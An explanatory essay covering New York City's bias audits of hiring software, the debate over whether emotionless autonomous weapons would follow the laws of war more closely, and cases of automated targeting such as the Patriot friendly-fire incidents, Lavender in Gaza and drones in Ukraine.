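Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or be hiding a bad result. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers who answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere.

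Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80. Some auditors, however, told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Their paper, *Auditing Work* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

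Employers have a good reason to withhold unfavorable audits. Anyone who wants to sue can use a published impact ratio of 0.70 as evidence, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than New York City's fines for not publishing an audit. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than unpublished ones.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits its team could find up to November 2024. Two of the six team members work for the ACLU, which has criticised hiring software. The paper found a ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. This can be consistent with the nine in 386 because a single audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about 42% of audits will contain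 at least one. It could therefore be true both that nearly all of a vendor's ratios pass, as the vendor might say, and that audits often find a problem, as a critic might say.

The audits also had more basic flaws. By definition an impact ratio can't be greater than 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that was. About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the city allows when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had nothing to do with the tool. Several employers that used HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits whose results seemed to come from the same analysis. Readers could not tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the company that posted the audit.

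### Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation.

Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people who did not give their sex. The auditor still reports an impact ratio of 0.70. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 21 of 150 women, or 14%, and the actual ratio is 0.47. If it selected all 50, the rate is 71 of 150, or 47%, and the actual ratio is 1.58.

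Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumes an extreme case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could publish such a range with very little extra work.

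### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025, the commissioner of DCWP, which enforces the law, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for enforcement, and had not had a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city was partly responsible for the small number of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

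DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Both reviews covered only companies that had tried to comply, not employers that had published nothing.

Critics disagree about how far the law itself is to blame. Wright and colleagues say it gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it does, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and carried out the ones with the repeated HireVue results. They report that DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It refused to look systematically for violations beyond complaints, to study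 why so few people complain, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who once led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. Law firms benefit from such warnings, and Levine's early work has centred on prices and subscriptions as well as algorithms, so it is too early to say whether employers will publish more.

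### Audits that vendors commissioned

HireVue and pymetrics paid for audits before any law required them. HireVue hired the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of such software. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it covered only one use, a ready-made test for people early in their careers. It did not examine the facial analysis for which critics had attacked HireVue. The announcement referred to "assessments" in general, and few customers were likely to check what the audit had covered.

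Pymetrics sold games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. An employer's successful staff played them, and a model learned to pick applicants who played similarly. The company said that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the source code and reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that it did what the company said. This was a stronger audit than Local Law 144 requires, because the auditors could see the software and published their methods. But they did not test whether people who do well at the games do well at the job. Pymetrics also paid for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees.

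Neither payment proves that the auditors were dishonest. The vendor influenced the audit earlier, when it agreed on which product and which question the audit would cover. Some vendors have claimed much more than their Local Law 144 audits support. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor gave tools "pass" marks when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which it had failed a tool.

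### When vendors describe themselves

Some buyers ask the vendor to fill in a form instead. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of American state and local governments asks its AI vendors. The products were not hiring tools, but the vendors' incentives are similar. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

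More than half of the forms (21) gave no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number without describing the test behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for.

Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form partly as a way to attract customers, since the coalition publishes the answers, but they also worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. Some officials still found the forms useful because a vague answer showed them what to ask next. A city can follow up this way because it can refuse to buy until it gets an answer, an option that a job applicant reading an audit summary on a careers page doesn't have.

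### Rules that ask for something else

Other governments have put less weight on audits and more on the employer's responsibility for the outcome.

| | Bias test | What applicants learn | Is a discriminatory effect unlawful under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, since 2023 | Yearly, by an independent auditor | That the employer uses a tool, and a summary of the audit | No, other laws apply |
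| California, since October 2025 | Not required, but counts as evidence | Nothing specific | Yes |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Not required | That the employer uses AI | Yes |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Not required, but may count as evidence | The tool's name and purpose, and the data it uses | Yes |
| European Union, from December 2027 | By the vendor, as part of wider checks | That the employer uses AI | No, other laws apply |

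California's regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how good and recent the test was. This gives employers there a reason to want a thorough audit, while in New York a cheap one satisfies the law equally well. The records should also help plaintiffs such as Mobley, who need data on the applicants a tool rejected.

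Illinois's House Bill 3773 makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed its rules on how to do so, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The zip code ban removes one of the hundreds of proxies in a CV, so the rule about effects matters more. But that rule depends on somebody finding a discriminatory effect, and Illinois does not require employers to look for one. Similarly, under Connecticut's new law, using an automated tool is no defence to a claim of discrimination.

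The EU's AI Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Vendors will have to check their training data for possible bias, document how the system works, keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. These duties require much more than a table of ratios, and they cover accuracy as well as bias. But for hiring tools the vendor generally certifies its own compliance, with no outside auditor. The EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

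### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Supporters of laws like New York's can point out that before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Researchers could expose the faults in 116 audits only because employers had to publish the audits. Companies don't have to publish impact ratios for their human interviewers. A simple test also gives auditors practice and lawmakers something to improve. Even Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for complying with the law, list problems with its measures and data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), in the hope that other cities will do better.

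Opponents answer that a weak audit can do harm by reassuring people. When the law took effect, NBC News told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer that posts an audit summary on its website may stop questioning the software, and an applicant who reads the summary may assume someone has checked for discrimination by age or disability. Firms that sell or buy cheap audits also have a reason to oppose stricter ones.

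Supporters are right that publishing audits is useful, but so far the law has produced better evidence about audits than about hiring tools. A low ratio based on enough applicants is a good reason to investigate a tool, but a high ratio is weak evidence that the tool is fair, because a random draw, a pooled sample or missing records can all produce one. Much of this could be fixed without new research. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit in one public register, and that auditors report ranges for missing data and use the cut-offs employers actually apply. The city could also use the register to see which employers claim to have no tool to audit, if they had to file that claim too.

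## Whether a machine without emotions would fight more lawfully

Vendors say hiring software can't discriminate because its inputs don't include an applicant's race or sex. Some defenders of autonomous weapons similarly argue that a machine could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it has no feelings and so can't kill out of fear, anger or revenge.

### What the rules of war require

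Suppose an army spots an ammunition truck beside a busy market. Three rules limit what it may do:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and their property. The army may aim at the truck but not at the market. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
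- Precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the truck carries, using a smaller bomb or waiting until the market closes.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand, so an attack can kill civilians without being illegal. A soldier may also lawfully shoot someone whom a more merciful soldier would spare. A weapon that fights more lawfully therefore won't necessarily kill fewer civilians.

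### Arkin's argument

The fullest case for these weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund. He made it in a 2009 book and again, a year later, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. It needs five premises:

- Soldiers break the laws of war partly because of fear, anger and a desire for revenge.
- A robot has none of these feelings and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure.
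- Programmers can write the legal limits into its software.
- It can sense enough to apply those limits.
- Commanders will let it hold fire.

Only the first two premises are about emotion, but speakers often slide from saying that a machine feels nothing to saying that it is more precise. In 2005 Gordon Johnson, of the US military's Joint Forces Command, told the New York Times that robots don't get hungry and aren't afraid. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey answered, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Precision doesn't depend on a lack of emotion, since a landmine is never angry but can't tell a soldier from a child, and an enraged officer can kill a family with a very accurate missile.

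### How much harm comes from passion

Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines thought civilians were owed dignity and respect, and 17% of all the troops surveyed thought every civilian should be treated as an insurgent.

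These alarming figures don't show that anger is the main cause of mistreatment. Even if anger caused the whole difference between the two groups, about half of the incidents among angry troops would have happened anyway, so something other than anger must explain at least half of all the mistreatment. The 10% figure also covers blows and damage to property, so it is only indirect evidence about unlawful killing.

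Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes revenge and frustration, but also weak leadership, poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not be frustrated, but it could still receive a bad order. In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, written for a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, Dawes (2022) argues that atrocities generally come from systems rather than cruel personalities. He adds that most harm to civilians comes from collateral damage, mistakes and the gradual acceptance of both.

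*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), which opposes autonomous weapons, cites an analysis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to people misidentifying their targets. This figure supports the case for precision more than the case against emotion, though the two are connected because stress makes people see what they expect to see. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some researchers believe this happened partly because the crew ignored information that didn't fit their beliefs. A machine might avoid that error, but it would save lives only if it identified aircraft more accurately than the crew did.

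### Inside the ethical governor

To build legal limits into a weapon, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons themselves. His laboratory tested a prototype on a simulated drone. The governor works as follows:

1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
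2. It loads prohibitions taken from the laws of war, together with the mission's rules of engagement, which say when troops may or must use force.
3. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, and reports which one.
4. It also blocks the attack unless the rules of engagement require it. Permission to fire is not enough.
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
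6. It compares that harm with a score from 1 to 5 for the target's military importance, and fires only if a table allows it.

In one test, the simulated drone found enemy troops gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor selected a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

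The table in the prototype used invented values. It allowed no collateral damage for a target of importance 1, a low level for importance 2, a medium level for importance 3 or 4, and a high level for importance 5. The programmers who write such a table and the officers who score the targets decide when harm to civilians is excessive. The governor then applies their decision consistently, much as a county's risk score applies whatever cut-off officials have chosen.

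Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, which military software already helped with when he wrote. The hard one is deciding whether to attack at all. If the target is near a school with 200 children, he says, the software might find a bomb that kills only 50 of them, but this doesn't settle whether the target is worth any of their lives.

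Defenders can reply that a commander judges proportionality before launch and leaves the machine an easier task. The philosopher Deane Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argue that people always make the decision to kill, because the weapon only carries out their instructions. This is convincing for a missile that reaches its target in a minute, but less so for a weapon that searches a city for hours, because the situation the commander assessed may have changed. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of an aircraft that has found an enemy leader when a school bus drives into the scene. Either a weapon that searches for that long needs to judge proportionality itself, or the commander needs to limit where and for how long it can search.

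### What a robot can recognise

The governor can only apply the rule of distinction if another program has correctly identified the target, which Arkin lists among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. The simulation gave the drone the correct identification. Sharkey named three obstacles in 2012. Sensors could detect a human being but little else about them. The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which a programmer cannot turn into code. Machines also lacked the common sense to interpret what they saw. Human Rights Watch described a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A robot in the soldier's place might see two armed people and a third charging towards it.

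Part of this objection is now out of date. Software can now describe in words what people in a photograph are doing, and it might well recognise the toy guns in a clear picture. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had warned in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons because of the current state of technology. Identification is also much easier in some settings than in others. A tank doesn't look like a family car, and in submarine warfare there may be no civilian targets.

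When fighters are rare in a crowd, even a very accurate weapon can flag mostly civilians. Suppose a weapon scans 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 95% of the time. It flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so 72% of the people it flags are civilians. For nine out of ten flags to be right, it could mistake no more than about one civilian in 460 for a fighter. An enemy who knows what the weapon looks for will also try to fool it.

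Arkin has a good reply, which is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, so he has a reason to shoot first. An army that is willing to lose a robot can tell it to wait until it is nearly certain that its target is a fighter. But a stricter threshold also lets more real fighters get away.

A machine can also reproduce the effects of human fear. Renic and Schwarz point out that software learns to recognise an "enemy" from images that people have labelled. If nervous soldiers labelled young men in a certain district as threats, the software would label them the same way, even though it feels no fear. Dawes compares this to the Amazon program that learned to mark down women's CVs.

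### Whether commanders would let it wait

Arkin hopes that robots can protect civilians "ideally without erosion of mission performance". A commander whose own troops are safe can be more patient. But armies also want these weapons because they are fast, and Arkin lists faster target engagement among their benefits. Renic and Schwarz quote General John Murray, who asked an audience at a military academy in 2021 whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions about a swarm of attacking robots, and whether a human was necessary at all. A robot that waits for certainty loses some of its speed advantage. Dawes cites the analyst Paul Scharre's warning that countries may cut corners on safety to deploy their weapons before their rivals do.

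One advantage of Arkin's design over an order shouted on a battlefield is that its threshold and prohibitions are written down. An army seeking restraint could inspect and test them, and the design requires special permission from two people to change the rules that come from the laws of war. But one that didn't want restraint could lower the threshold just as easily, and outsiders would probably not find out.

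Arkin also suggests that robots could monitor troops "independently and objectively" and report violations. In the Iraq survey, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, so an outside witness is needed. An unarmed robot could do this job as well as an armed one.

### Compassion and dignity

Human Rights Watch concedes that there is "some merit" to the argument that machines would fight more lawfully because they don't feel fear or rage. Its main objection is that removing emotions also removes compassion, which can protect people when the law doesn't. For example, it may be lawful for a soldier to shoot a child who points a gun at him, but a soldier who thinks of his own children might try to capture the child instead. Human Rights Watch adds that even hardened troops sometimes refuse a dictator's orders to fire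 on their own people, and robots would not refuse.

Both sides cite soldiers' reluctance to kill as evidence. Arkin uses a US Army interview study from the Second World War to show how hard it is to turn people into soldiers. Only 15% of the 400 men in the study had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how reliable these figures are. Human Rights Watch instead quotes a writer who calls the reluctance to kill the most powerful restraint in war.

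The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes (2012) replied to Human Rights Watch by asking, in the title of his article, whether it preferred indiscriminate humans to discriminating robots. He assumes that the robots would distinguish civilians from combatants, but he has a point, since mercy that depends on a soldier's mood is unreliable. An army could also turn some mercy into rules, for example by forbidding a robot to shoot anyone who looks like a child, but only for cases that somebody had foreseen. Nobody has counted how many people compassion saves in war and how many rage kills, so the argument from compassion can't show which kind of fighter would kill fewer civilians.

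Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object. Renic and Schwarz quote him as saying that the victim has no way, "futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". On this view, it would be wrong for a machine to kill even a lawful target in a fully lawful attack.

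One difficulty for the argument from dignity is that a person under an artillery barrage can't appeal to anyone's humanity either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a human or a machine kills a soldier. Renic and Schwarz answer that it matters because of how the target is chosen. Someone who fires artillery can at least consider whether the people under it deserve to be attacked, while a machine doesn't understand what a person is worth. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, finds the theory behind such objections weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban. The argument applies mainly to weapons that target people, so it gives little reason to ban a system that shoots down incoming rockets.

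### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz also challenge the idea that killing is lawful if it is done calmly. They accept that soldiers driven by rage and fear have murdered innocent people for as long as there have been wars. But they argue that some of the worst violence in history was organised and largely unemotional, and that autonomous weapons are closer to this kind of violence.

Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that lead ordinary people to take part in mass killing. In authorization, a superior approves the violence, so those who carry it out feel less responsible. Routinization breaks the work into small tasks, leaving few moments to ask whether it is right. Dehumanization turns the victims into a category. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three, since operators tend to defer to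 a machine they don't fully understand, have only seconds to act, and see a target as a set of data. Researchers have found automation bias among operators of many kinds of software, which makes the first effect plausible.

One example is the US war in Vietnam, where Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, measured progress by counting enemy dead. This rewarded troops for killing as many suspected enemies as possible, and Americans came to see anyone in loose-fitting Vietnamese clothes as a potential enemy. The reward would not have influenced Arkin's governor. But if an officer had entered those clothes as the mark of a fighter, the governor would have treated every farmer who wore them as a legitimate target, unless another rule blocked the attack.

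The American drone programme is a more recent example. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. Humans operated those drones, so the case shows that distance and routine can weaken restraint, but not that autonomy would weaken it further. Arkin also worries about the "numbed killing" that technology makes possible, but concludes that the technology needs built-in limits.

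Renic and Schwarz say they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. Their historical account refutes the idea that a lack of emotion is enough to make killing lawful. It is weaker evidence that a well-tested weapon with narrow limits would do more harm than the soldiers or bombers it replaced, because none of their examples involves such a weapon. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) respond to Heller's defence of these weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on their work to question how dependably such weapons would follow humanitarian law.

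### How the argument entered diplomacy

Arkin set conditions that people who borrow his argument often leave out. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed, and that developers still had to work out how to turn treaties into rules a machine can apply, identify combatants, and establish who is responsible for what the machine does. He hoped nobody would ever need such robots. In a 2015 guest article for IEEE Spectrum, he called a ban premature because there might be a moral imperative to use weapons that could reduce civilian casualties. But he supported the moratorium Heyns had proposed in 2013, so that developers would have to show that the weapons met legal standards before armies used them.

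The US government made a different case to the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva. United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper, lists five ways in which the technology could reduce the risk to civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves when they were no longer needed.
- Software that analyses video could make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
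- Better models could predict the effects of an attack.
- Automated targeting could hit military objects more accurately.
- Robots could reduce the need for troops to fire immediately in self-defence.

The paper argues mostly from precision and precaution. For example, a commander who knows more about an area can choose a better angle of attack or decide not to strike certain buildings. The paper never argues that machines are better because they have no emotions. It comes closest to Arkin on self-defence, where it says that troops at a safer distance can show "tactical patience", but it attributes this to the troops' safety, not to the machine's lack of emotion.

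The paper's strongest examples do not involve a machine that decides whom to kill. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge before destroying it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. People had chosen the bridge, and the bombs only hit it more accurately. The paper also cites a missile under development, designed to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target, as well as drones that scout ahead of patrols and guns that shoot down incoming rockets. These are good reasons to use guidance systems, remote control and automatic defences, but they provide little evidence about whether software can tell a farmer from an insurgent. The paper gives no test results on that question.

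It nevertheless concludes that governments should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" the technology. At the September 2020 talks, the United States repeated the five benefits in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) and proposed that governments begin by cataloguing examples. In 2021 a US government commission on AI wrote that autonomous weapons "could improve compliance with International Humanitarian Law" if they were properly designed, tested and used.

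The Red Cross raised an objection based on human dignity at the same talks in 2018. In an excerpt published by the Arms Control Association, it said that the loss of human control, responsibility and dignity might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, and could even limit those aimed at objects. The American examples don't answer this objection, because more accurate targeting would not remove the concern.

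## What automated targeting has done in war, and the treaty talks

Armies had used highly automated weapons in combat for years before the United States told the UN talks that automated targeting could spare civilians. They have used more since, but there is little public information about how well these weapons work.

The word "precise" can mean that the software picks the right target, that the weapon lands where someone aimed it, or that fewer civilians die. A bomb can land exactly where an officer aimed it and still kill a family because he picked the wrong house.

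Decision-support software recommends targets and a person decides whether to attack them, while an autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for that decision. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) covers several digital tools that the Israeli army has used in Gaza, including Lavender, which marks people, and the Gospel, which marks buildings. Neither of these two can fire a weapon, but in practice the difference from an autonomous weapon shrinks if the person approves whatever the software recommends.

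### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published a short summary of its review, but the full report is classified. The board found that Patriot had done its job well. Batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth.

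The panel said that the friendly-fire incidents had complex causes and that it often had too little data to pin them down, but it identified several failings. The radio system that aircraft use to signal that they are friendly had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Crews operated Patriot in a "largely automatic" way, and the army had trained them "to trust the system's software".

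That trust would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew has seconds to respond. But in Iraq, Patriot faced nine missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel pointed out that batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. But Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. A pilot could quote the first figure and a seller the second, much as ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same mistaken flags by different totals.

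The crews were also badly placed to catch the software's mistakes. For twelve years, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied", according to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the laboratory's team blamed "undisciplined automation" for some of the crews' poor awareness of their surroundings. Both the team and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control.

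A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the review had confirmed the system performed as designed. He may have been right, because the panel objected to the design itself, which it said suited a different war.

The shootdowns don't prove that people would have done better. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes them to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Nobody has published an estimate of how many friendly aircraft the crews would have shot down, or how many missiles they would have missed, if they had made every decision themselves.

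### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew news site, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli army chose targets in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI systems in the war. The outlets shared the officers' accounts in advance with The Guardian, which reported them in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024).

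The officers said that Lavender, built by the army's signals intelligence unit, searched large amounts of data for people who resembled known militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and those with high scores became potential targets. Four officers said that early in the war it listed as many as 37,000 men whom it had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

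According to the officers, the unit checked a random sample of the predictions and concluded that they were 90% accurate, and the army then approved Lavender for wide use. If that means nine in ten of the men marked were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. That is one in ten of the men marked, but only about one in 600 of the roughly 2.2 million people in Gaza who were not militants, so, as with Patriot, the error rate can sound alarming or tiny depending on which group it is a share of.

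The 90% figure also depends on who counted as a militant. One officer said the number of targets kept changing with how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broad definition, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The unit that built the system also judged the sample, presumably using its own intelligence. If its files wrongly tied a man to Hamas, the check would have counted that mistake as a correct identification, just as a risk score is counted as correct when it predicts a wrongful arrest.

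One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to a passage from the original article, reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), this time was spent checking that the target was male. That check can catch a woman the machine has marked, but not a male shopkeeper it has mistaken for a fighter. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

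Another officer said he had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. He said everyone there had lost people in the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This resembles Arkin's argument that a machine without anger would judge better than a soldier. But the same group of officers described commanders shouting for more targets, and one thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge". Although Lavender had no emotions, angry people could still decide how broadly to define a militant and how many bystanders to kill.

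Two of the officers said they were allowed in the first weeks to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking militant, usually with unguided bombs that destroyed his whole home. If their account is right, Lavender's accuracy mattered less than that limit. At 90% accuracy, ten strikes on men it had marked would hit about one man by mistake, while the rules would have allowed 150 to 200 bystanders to die.

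Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that an army can't set a tolerable number of deaths for a category of targets and assume that each strike will be proportionate. The same objection applies to the table in Arkin's prototype, which allowed a fixed level of harm for each grade of target.

The Israeli army (IDF) denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. On a web page first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to break international law. It says that an analyst must identify every target, another officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike separately. It also says that nobody may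 rely on the database alone to identify a person as a target.

The army also says its tools make analysis "more informed and precise, and less prone to errors", but gives no error figures. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army doesn't seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* contrasts the denial with a 2021 newspaper report in which an Israeli intelligence official said the country had won its first "AI war".

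Fortune couldn't verify what the officers said. Their accounts agree, and some of them defended the system, so they are less likely to have coordinated a false story. But an officer who approves names may not see the checks that come later. Both sides could be partly accurate, because the army's page describes its rules and the officers describe how people behaved. An analyst could follow a rule to examine each suggestion and still spend 20 seconds or less on it. To settle the matter, an outsider would need records of what each analyst looked at before each strike.

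### Drones in Ukraine

Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. A soldier usually flies an attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, so both armies jam these links. Software that recognises a target lets the drone finish its attack after the link fails.

A frontline user quoted by Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, says the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot can't see, and mark it with a square. His report's headline says such systems find and hit targets without an operator. A more cautious report from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), says AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but can't yet fully replace the operator.

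These reports may describe two different things. If a pilot picks out a tank and the software only steers the last kilometre, the pilot has chosen the target, as the crews who bombed the Thanh Hoa bridge did. If a soldier sends the drone to a stretch of road and the software attacks the first vehicle that looks like a tank, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The same drone might do either, depending on its settings.

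In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) expects the war to hasten the move to fully autonomous weapons. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say there has been no widespread rollout of drones that can strike independently, and that armies have used them only in select instances. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone.

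Supporters of these drones talk mostly about survival and military advantage. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country under attack should balance survival against ethics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). He has a commercial interest because he founded Perennial Autonomy, which makes AI-enabled drones.

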